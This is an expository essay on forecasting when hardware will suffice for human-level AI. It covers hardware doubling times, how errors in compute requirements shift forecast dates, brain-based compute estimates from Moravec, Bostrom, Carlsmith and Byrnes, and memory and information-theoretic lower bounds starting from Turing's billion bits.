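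Memory bandwidth has become a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. ALLPCB gives doubling times for AI hardware of about 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, 4 years for memory capacity and 4.1 years for memory bandwidth. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth only about 5-fold. The GTX 580 in the table could fetch 1.9 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, and performed about 8 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. The RTX 4090 performs about 80. If a program does few operations on each byte, the date when hardware could run it fast enough therefore depends on the growth of bandwidth.

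Memory prices can also rise. From late 2025, the main manufacturers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, leaving too little ordinary memory for other buyers. Contract prices more than doubled within months, and Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. During the 2026 shortage, a fixed budget bought less memory than it had a year or two earlier. For a program limited by memory, each doubling of the price cancels one doubling time of progress, or about two years at the pace from the Cray-1 to the RTX 4090.

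### From an error in the requirement to an error in the date

Suppose the available hardware doubles every T years, so that t years from now it is H₀ × 2^(t/T), where H₀ is today's amount. It reaches the requirement C when

t = T × log₂(C / H₀).

Now suppose that the true requirement is k times as large. Replacing C with kC adds T × log₂(k) to the result, and today's amount drops out of the difference:

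shift = doubling time × log₂(factor).

A tenfold error equals about 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), so it moves the date by 5 years if hardware doubles every 18 months and by 8.3 years if it doubles every 30 months. A thousandfold error moves the date by 15 years in the first case and 25 in the second. The table applies the formula to the trends above.

| What grows | Doubling time | Shift for a tenfold error | Shift for a thousandfold error |
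|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, 1945–1980 | 1.9 years | 6.2 years | 19 years |
| Computation per dollar, 1980–2006 | 1.1 years | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 17 years |
| AI supercomputer performance per dollar, 2019–2025 | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 25 years |
| Memory bandwidth of AI chips | 4.1 years | 14 years | 41 years |
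| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest single site since August 2024 | 7 months | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |

Hardware forecasts are possible because even large errors in the formula's inputs change the calculated date relatively little. With an 18-month doubling time, estimates of C that differ by a factor of a thousand give dates only 15 years apart. The same applies to errors in H. Counting 16-bit operations for a program that needs 32-bit arithmetic overstates the hardware about tenfold, which makes the calculated date eight years too early if the doubling time is 30 months.

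The historical record contradicts the assumption of a constant doubling time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six long series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. A constant doubling time failed the statistical test in all six, but growth with shrinking doubling times did not. The more recent slowdown in price-performance shows that doubling times can also lengthen.

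When the rate of price decline changes, overestimating a hardware requirement can shift the estimated date by a different amount than underestimating it by the same factor. Suppose a calculation based on Nordhaus's prices gives 1985 for some capability. If the true requirement is ten times higher, the date moves to 1988, because prices fell very fast over those three years. If it is ten times lower, the date moves back to about 1975, because prices fell slowly in the decade before 1985.

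The bottom rows of the table need the most caution. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow a thousandfold in under six years. Starting from the cost of the Amazon site, and with performance per dollar still improving by 49% a year, it would then cost more than $7 trillion. Short doubling times like these are therefore usable only for small errors.

### What a jump in spending does

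Spending more increases a project's computing speed in the same way as hardware progress, even if chips don't improve. If a dollar buys p(t) of computing speed in year t, a budget of B dollars buys H(t, B) = B × p(t). If performance per dollar doubles every T years, a project that multiplies its budget by m reaches any given requirement T × log₂(m) years earlier.

Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, while xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion, which is 35 times as much, or 5.1 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 30 months, Summit's buyers would have had to wait almost 13 years before their budget bought as much computing power as $7 billion did in 2019. If it doubles every 18 months, they would have had to wait just under 8 years. A forecaster in 2019 who projected chip prices perfectly but assumed a fixed budget would therefore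 have predicted a computer of that power about 8 to 13 years too late.

If spending grows steadily, the computation it buys grows each year by the product of the growth factors for spending and performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply that computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from better chips.

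Higher spending can make up for only a limited number of doublings in computing power per dollar, however. MIT FutureTech calculates that no budget in 1946 could have paid to train a current frontier model on ENIACs. Budgets also can't keep growing at the present rate, because spending on training would exceed the world's entire economic output by 2040, according to MIT FutureTech. Pilz and colleagues project that, if their trends continue, the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main obstacle.

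Once budgets stop growing, when a capability that is still out of reach becomes possible depends only on price-performance. If available computation grows fivefold a year, a project that needs ten times as much as is available has to wait about 17 months. With a flat budget, the wait is 5.6 years if performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and 8.3 years if it doubles every 30 months.

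## Estimating the requirement from the human brain

The human brain is the only system known to do all the intellectual work that people do, so most estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI start from it. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²⁵ operations per second. Much of that spread comes from different assumptions about what the computer has to copy. A program that only produces the same results as the brain needs far fewer operations per second than one that simulates the brain's cells.

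### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, showing whether there is an edge or a movement there, and the retina processes about ten images a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

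- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the least secure. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, but on Moravec's own figures it has only 1,000 times as many neurons (100 billion against 100 million). Scaling by neurons would give 1 million MIPS instead of 100 million. When he repeated the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he compared the weight of the brain with that of the retina's processing circuitry alone. This gave a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up to reach the same 100 million MIPS.

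Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second with special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue as equal to a 3-million-MIPS computer, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the closeness of the match as support for his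 estimate.

This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed only 30,000 MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have seemed just as plausible. Only a machine that needed much more than 100 million MIPS to play at Kasparov's level would have counted against the estimate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a person.

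### Counting signals between neurons

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting its signals. He took 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, with 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. For the lower figure he used Moravec's 10¹⁴.

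The result depends heavily on the assumed firing rate of neurons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, 100 to 1,000 times lower than Bostrom's. That change alone lowers Bostrom's product to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, closing most of the gap with Moravec's figure.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of using the brain to estimate what computing speed would be enough to match it. His summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives the estimates from each method.

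He puts most weight on the **mechanistic method**, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce its performance. A model can leave out most of what happens inside a cell, he argues, because a process there affects performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. His formula has three terms:

total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + other signalling

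For ordinary signalling, Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Simple models need about one operation per signal, but he allows up to 100 in case the signals' effects are more complicated, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The model must also compute when each neuron fires. He allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of that range would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe a neuron's electrical behaviour in more detail than he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider necessary.

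Learning is a large source of uncertainty, but he thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because some of its processes are slow. He expects other signalling, such as chemical signals outside the synapses, to add little, because these mechanisms are slower, less precise or less common.

The **functional method** generalizes Moravec's approach. It estimates the computing power needed to do the work of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applies scaling factors of 10³ to 10⁶ to Moravec's figure for the retina and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are much higher, at about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

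Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. In his high-end case, Carlsmith assumes that fully human-level recognition would take 1,000 times as much, or 10¹³ FLOP/s, and that people use only 1% of the primary visual cortex for it. That 1% contains 0.003 to 0.03% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls his values for these inputs "very made-up".

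The **limit method** uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Using the brain's power of about 20 watts, an ideal computer could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ with 8-bit numbers. The requirement could still be higher, because the limit applies only to operations that erase bits, and the brain may compute in ways that erase few. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the requirement is far lower.

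The **communication method** compares how fast information moves in brains and in computers. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they crossed per second in a standard test. Applying that ratio to the brain suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In a looser comparison, Christiano thought the brain moves information no better than a single V100, a graphics processor with a peak of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked neither estimate. The two differ by at least a hundredfold, so the method can't yet establish much about the brain's requirement.

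Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and he gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are subjective, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Cotra later used his work in her forecast of training requirements.

### Copying the brain or doing its job

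The computation needed to simulate the brain rises steeply with the level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Grace (2015) lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. Simulating the firing of each neuron takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, simulating the electrical state of the cells takes 10²², and including their chemistry takes 10²⁵. Carlsmith cites a further figure from the same study, 10⁴³ FLOP/s for simulating the behaviour of single molecules. If simulating neuron firing is enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour, then matching the brain's performance doesn't require more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

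In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a pocket calculator to explain the difference. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate the calculator's chip transistor by transistor, tracking thousands of components from moment to moment as the simulated chip does the multiplication. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

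Emulators for old game consoles show how greater fidelity raises hardware requirements. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 MHz. In the 1990s, 25 MHz PCs could play its games well, though some games needed special patches. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3 GHz PC. Fidelity had raised the necessary clock speed about 120-fold, and the gap in computing power was larger because a 2011 processor also did more in each cycle. DICE simulates every transistor of very old games. Even for Pong, a 1972 game with two paddles and a ball, the fastest PC of 2011 could not run DICE at full speed.

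The analogy is good evidence that a count of the brain's parts can greatly overstate the computation needed to do what the brain does, but weaker evidence that anyone will find the more efficient program. People who write emulators can find out what each of the console's instructions is supposed to do, and nobody has a comparable manual for the brain. Bostrom pointed out that programmers must know what a group of a thousand neurons does before they can replace it with something that needs less computation. If they can learn that only by building a whole artificial brain, the less efficient version has to come first. The first human-level system might then need 10¹⁷ operations per second, even if later ones need only 10¹⁴.

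A faithful copy also requires a map of the brain's wiring. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report, which estimated that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons.

### Could one gaming PC be enough?

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card is fast enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. He bases this on an adjusted version of Carlsmith's count of signals in the brain. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that treated all neurons like the large cells of the cortex, which have thousands of synapses each. He also thinks 0.1 signals a second per synapse is a better guess than 1, and uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second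 for the whole brain. He allows one operation per signal, partly because one plausible account of what the large cortical cells compute is "just some ANDs and ORs". This gives a requirement of at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the card's peak of 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes argues that the true requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly instead of simulating neurons. He admits that he gives no justification for this factor. His conclusion does not need the full reduction, since the card roughly matches the top of his range without it. The factor serves as a safety margin, just large enough to cover Carlsmith's most generous allowance of 100 operations per signal.

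His 75% applies to a mature program, running three years after it becomes widely known how to build human-level AI. By human level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85% probability that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. He kept both probabilities in 2024, after raising his estimate of how much the brain stores.

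Others expect a much higher requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even though he considered their standard of ability far easier to meet. He suspected that they were imagining larger versions of existing models, with no important improvement in methods. Similarly, his own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with more hardware, and still not find it a few years later. Carlsmith's figures don't account for this possibility, since they assume the right software.

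### Objections to the counts

One operation per signal may be far too few if neurons are complicated. Eric Jonas, a scientist Carlsmith interviewed, said that the computation he could imagine a single cell doing had become several orders of magnitude more complex over 20 years. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues modelled a neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network. If every neuron needed such a network, modelling the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Some owl neurons also detect the timing of sounds to within ten microseconds, which a model with coarse time steps would miss.

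The neural-network result shows one way to imitate a neuron, but nobody has shown that it needs the least computation. Applying the same kind of count to every transistor in a computer would overstate how much computation the computer does. Bostrom calculated that time steps of one millisecond would raise his figure tenfold and delay his date by three to five years, but he thought finer timing mattered only in a few special cases, such as locating sounds. These arguments make 10²¹ look unnecessarily high, but they can't exclude it, because neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal.

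The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. Carlsmith notes that, besides detecting edges and motion, it can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in lighting. It also learns less than the rest of the brain. Both points suggest that Moravec's figure is too low.

Other differences suggest that Moravec's estimate is too high. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, written around 2009, argues that evolution has probably optimised the retina heavily for computation, whereas much of the brain consists of wiring. It cuts Moravec's figure to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. Bostrom likewise saw no reason to expect the cortex to be less redundant than the retina. These arguments address the objection that the retina is unusually simple tissue, but not that Moravec left out part of the retina's work. Including that work could greatly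 raise the total, though the networks that predict the retina's output may use many more operations than the task needs.

Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's estimate, accepts the figure of about 10¹⁴ signals a second but objects to the comparison with a graphics card. Graphics cards reach their peak speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. A card would have to fill the gaps with zeros and update 10¹⁵ synapses 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. He calculated that even without the zeros, moving the data would take about 100 cards.

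Byrnes replies that an AI need not use the brain's circuit. He roughly estimates that GPT-3 does a comparable amount of thinking with about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas use. By Cannell's own numbers, the two use about the same number of operations. Either result makes it doubtful that every program needs 10¹⁷, though that may still be the right figure for running a brain's circuit on such cards.

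### Why the minimum may be lower

As with Carlsmith's bridge, these figures are only upper bounds on the minimum, and there are good reasons to expect the true minimum to be lower. The brain evolved with slow cells and a limited energy supply, and evolution could never restart the design from scratch. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum, which he says contains half the brain's neurons, mainly makes up for how slowly neurons carry signals, a problem a chip would not have. The brain is also extremely inefficient at arithmetic. Moravec wrote in Scientific American that a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do in milliseconds the calculations that take a person minutes.

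The Foresight post offers something closer to a lower limit. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so evolution would have favoured smaller ones if they worked as well. The post therefore argues that human-level thought probably doesn't need much less than 10¹³ operations per second. But the argument only covers brains that evolution could reach by small changes, and programmers aren't limited to those. Christiano suspected that for some tasks the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. The brain's speed would be near the true minimum for those tasks, but nobody has identified such a task and proved that this is the case.

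### The forecasts against the machines of 2026

In 1998 Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Ten years later, in an article that went online in 2009, he wrote that reaching that speed would take another 20 or 30 years, which moved the date to between 2028 and 2039. His own examples suggest that the date moved because computers were improving more slowly than he had expected. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) mentioned a $1,600 laptop with more than 500 MIPS, and in the 2008 version of the article he mentioned a $1,099 laptop with about 10,000 MIPS. Speed had therefore doubled about every two years, whereas his 1998 paper had it doubling every year. The 2008 laptop was still 10,000 times too slow, and at two years per doubling, making up the difference would take 27 years.

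The earlier forecast proved better. Grace converts 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card, reached that speed in 2020 at a list price of $699. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the date is 2025, when the $1,999 RTX 5090 graphics card passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A fast desktop processor with 16 cores, running at 5 GHz and completing four instructions per cycle, manages only about 320,000 MIPS, roughly 1/300 of the requirement. Graphics cards are a fair standard for Moravec's calculation because edge detection repeats a few instructions across a million image points, which is the work they do best, but they would be a poor standard for a program that can't split its work this way.

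However, the cards fall far short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, which is the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, or about 3,000 times the RTX 5090's memory. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less.

The table shows when hardware passed each estimate. The dates for the largest computer come from the TOP500 ranking, except that the 10²¹ row uses the 16-bit peak of Colossus 2. The last column starts from the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed and assumes that speed per dollar doubles every 30 months, so its later dates are extrapolations. The 10¹⁶ estimate is from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

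| Estimate | Operations per second | Largest computer | Gaming card at about $1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina; Byrnes, top of his range | 10¹⁴ | 2005 | about 2023 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | about 2031 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 2011 | about 2040 |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10¹⁷ | 2018 | about 2048 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2022 | about 2056 |
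| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance that more is needed | 10²¹ | 2026 | about 2080 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of cells | 10²² | not yet | about 2090 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | not yet | after 2100 |

Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s between 2015 and 2024, and both happened within those ranges. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, but the RTX 3080 was about 300 times too slow by his own estimate of the brain's speed. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that $1 million might buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as early as 2019 if supercomputer trends continued, or in 2042 if retail trends did. In 2026, $1 million buys about 24 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which together reach 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the 2019 date was much too early.

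Reaching these speeds did not by itself produce human-level AI. In October 2005, a few months after the largest computer passed Moravec's figure, several driverless cars completed a 132-mile desert course, then a major advance. Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour in 2015. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

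By 2020, the main obstacle to running the best language model at home was memory rather than speed. Producing ten word fragments a second with GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, a ninth of the RTX 3080's peak. But GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each, and the card has 10 GB of memory. Cards with 16 GB can now run much better models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025, which writes programs and works through mathematical problems. The strongest systems of 2026 run on data-centre chips, and no program known to fit on a gaming card does all the intellectual work that people do.

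Moravec also misjudged who would pay for the hardware. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he based his forecast on a $1,000 machine. Companies instead spend billions of dollars on computers for AI because they can train a system once and then run many copies. Moravec himself had predicted that large factory computers would train robots and copy the results into cheaper machines.

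Moravec's forecasts for robots were less accurate than his forecast for hardware. In Scientific American he predicted that by 2010 robots with 20,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard would vacuum, dust and take out the garbage. Some desktop computers had already passed that speed by 2008, reaching 50,000 MIPS. Robot vacuum cleaners that map their rooms are now common, but robots that do the rest of the housework are still rare. Computers learned to hold a conversation before robots could do these chores, although Moravec had expected social interaction to be among the last human skills that machines would match.

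Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers matched the whole brain. Housework may now be such a skill if his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain is right. But Carlsmith's estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a robot with a single gaming card is still about ten times slower than that, so the test would not yet apply.

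## Memory and data input as lower limits

Estimates based on the brain are upper bounds on the minimum hardware AI needs. The most promising lower bounds concern how much data a machine can store and take in. One of the earliest forecasts to give a date for AI was also based on storage.

### Turing's billion bits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play his imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "well", he meant that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

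Turing started from estimates that the brain stores 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits and favoured the lower end. He thought that most of this probably held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is 125 MB, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using and half the 2 × 10⁹ bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

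Turing thought the computers of 1950 were probably already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This is the weakest part of his argument, because the brain's 100 billion neurons work simultaneously, while those computers did one thing at a time. Their speed would let them do the work of only about a thousand neurons.

Turing thought the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. That comes to roughly 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the whole memory. He wanted a quicker method and proposed writing a simple program like a child's mind, then teaching it.

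The storage Turing predicted arrived on time. The Cray-2 supercomputer had 2 GB in 1985, and 128 MB became normal in new home computers around 2000. Programs that could meet his standard took longer. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of 30 judges in London, which just meets the standard, though the pose excused many of its mistakes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a stricter version, in which people talked for five minutes with a person and a program side by side. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona. With the same instructions, the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was 56%.

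Llama's parameters take up 810 GB at two bytes each, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. This is only an upper bound on the memory needed, so it doesn't show that he was wrong. ELIZA, a tiny chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23% in the same study, not far short of the 30% that Turing's standard requires. Llama's result does count against his view of speed, at least for current methods, because the model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment. ENIAC, at 500 operations a second, would take about 51 years to do that many.

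### What can be proved

A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. Suppose a machine must answer N yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. There are 2ᴺ possible lists of answers, so a machine with fewer than N bits has too few states to represent every list and must get some lists wrong. Some lists can be compressed, but fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If the machine may get 10% of its answers wrong, it still needs about 0.53N bits.

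The limit covers everything the machine can access, including its disk, its circuits and any network. It counts only knowledge that the machine can't compute from something shorter. A few lines of code can generate a multiplication table with a million entries, but a million random telephone numbers have to be stored. Most human knowledge falls between these two cases, and nobody has a general method for finding how far it can be compressed.

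If the right answer can depend on any of n numbers, a machine has to read all n, which takes at least n/k steps if it can read k at once. A similar limit applies to learning. Turing pointed out that if a pupil receives only rewards and punishments, the amount of information the teacher conveys can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. If each one carries one bit and the teacher gives one every second, conveying 10⁹ bits takes about 32 years. Turing therefore wanted to give his machine instructions in a language as well.

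*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to base a safety rule on such limits by asking which computers are too small to run a dangerous AI. It starts with the Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 KB of memory. A list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, so a typical person's vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit without compression, even without definitions. A simple simulation of 1,000 particles would not fit either, because it takes 72 bytes per particle, or 72,000 bytes. The author thinks somebody could probably also prove that 512 KB is too little for fluent language. Language programs often represent each word with at least 100 numbers, so at one byte per number, 512 KB holds only about 5,000 words.

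These calculations make the conclusion plausible but don't prove it. Compressing the word list threefold would reduce 20,000 words to about 50 KB, which fits. A program also doesn't have to represent each word with 100 numbers. The author argues that a Cray-1, with 8 MB, is probably safe too, because nobody has built human-level AI on one in nearly half a century. But this is only evidence about the programs people have found, and a smaller one could exist. In a comment on Byrnes's estimate, the author wrote that it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 home computer was too small.

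Program code may need very little memory. The author guesses that 64 KB could hold a program for training and running a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, along with a simple simulation of classical physics. If so, a useful lower limit on memory has to come from the knowledge the system has to store.

### Why general predictors must be complex

A powerful learner might need little knowledge at the start, because it could acquire the rest. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence by combining all the computable explanations of what it has seen so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that such a predictor could be universal in the sense that its predictions would converge on the truth for every sequence a computer can generate. Solomonoff's method takes only a few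 lines to define, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a prediction method computers can carry out cannot be both simple and very general. If a predictor eventually stops making mistakes on each sequence that a program of n bits or fewer can generate, the predictor itself must be at least about n bits long.

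The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given predictor:

1. Run the predictor and see which bit it expects next.
2. Output the opposite bit.
3. Show the predictor that bit, and repeat.

The predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this program would be shorter than n bits too, but the predictor was supposed to learn every sequence from programs of that length. The predictor therefore can't be much shorter than n bits. Legg also showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that a particular predictor is as powerful as they hope.

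The theorem is rigorous, but it gives no practical minimum for human-level AI, because people don't learn every sequence of any given complexity. Turing had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered each sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict its answers to new numbers from its earlier replies. A predictor covered by Legg's theorem would have to learn all sequences generated by programs of that size, including ones no person could learn. Yet the theorem requires the predictor to be only about as long as those programs, which would take up very little memory.

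A short program can also learn some very complex sequences. If a random block of a billion bits repeats forever, a program can store the block, detect the repetition, and then predict the rest perfectly, but it needs a billion bits of memory to do so. Likewise, the relevant minimum for an AI that learns about the world is the memory needed to store what it learns, which Legg's theorem doesn't address.

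### Human-level AI on a 286?

Yudkowsky made his guesses about old computers in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. Ngo had asked how much better algorithms could extend what existing hardware can do. The 1982 processor Yudkowsky had in mind was Intel's 286, and he meant intelligence at human speed, though perhaps with less fine motor control. About human ingenuity and the 1995 home computer, he said only that he "wouldn't be surprised". Byrnes wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that he knew of no written justification for either claim.

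Byrnes's own objection to the 286 is that it can address only 16 MB of memory. He suspects that human-level ability in a complicated world takes more stored knowledge than that. A program can sometimes save memory by recalculating facts when it needs them, but he thinks a 286 is probably too slow for this to help enough. The chip also falls short of Turing's estimate, since 16 MB is only about an eighth of a billion bits.

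Others object that the chip could not process visual input in real time. Suppose a 286 must catch a ball thrown from about four metres away, using black-and-white images of only 320 × 240 points. A basic image filter does nine multiplications and nine additions for each point. Each multiplication takes about 13 clock cycles and each addition about 7, so each point takes about 180 cycles. At 12.5 million cycles a second, one image takes 1.1 seconds. Estimating the ball's path from three images would take 3.3 seconds, and the ball would land before then.

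This shows that one method is too slow, but an engineer would use a better one. If the program looks at only one point in sixteen, it can process an image in 0.07 seconds. Once it has found the ball, it can search only the area around that spot in the next image. People do something similar, since the eye sees fine detail only in a small patch at the centre. The provable minimum is much lower, because the chip can read a whole image into memory in under 0.01 seconds.

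A stronger version of the objection uses the full output of the eye. On Moravec's figures, the optic nerve delivers about 10 million signals a second, which leaves a 286 with 1.25 cycles per signal. Its fastest instructions take two cycles, so it can't handle the signals one by one. But if each signal is a single bit, the chip can process sixteen at once, with 20 cycles for each group of sixteen. Human-like vision on a 286 therefore looks very unlikely, but the number of inputs doesn't rule it out.

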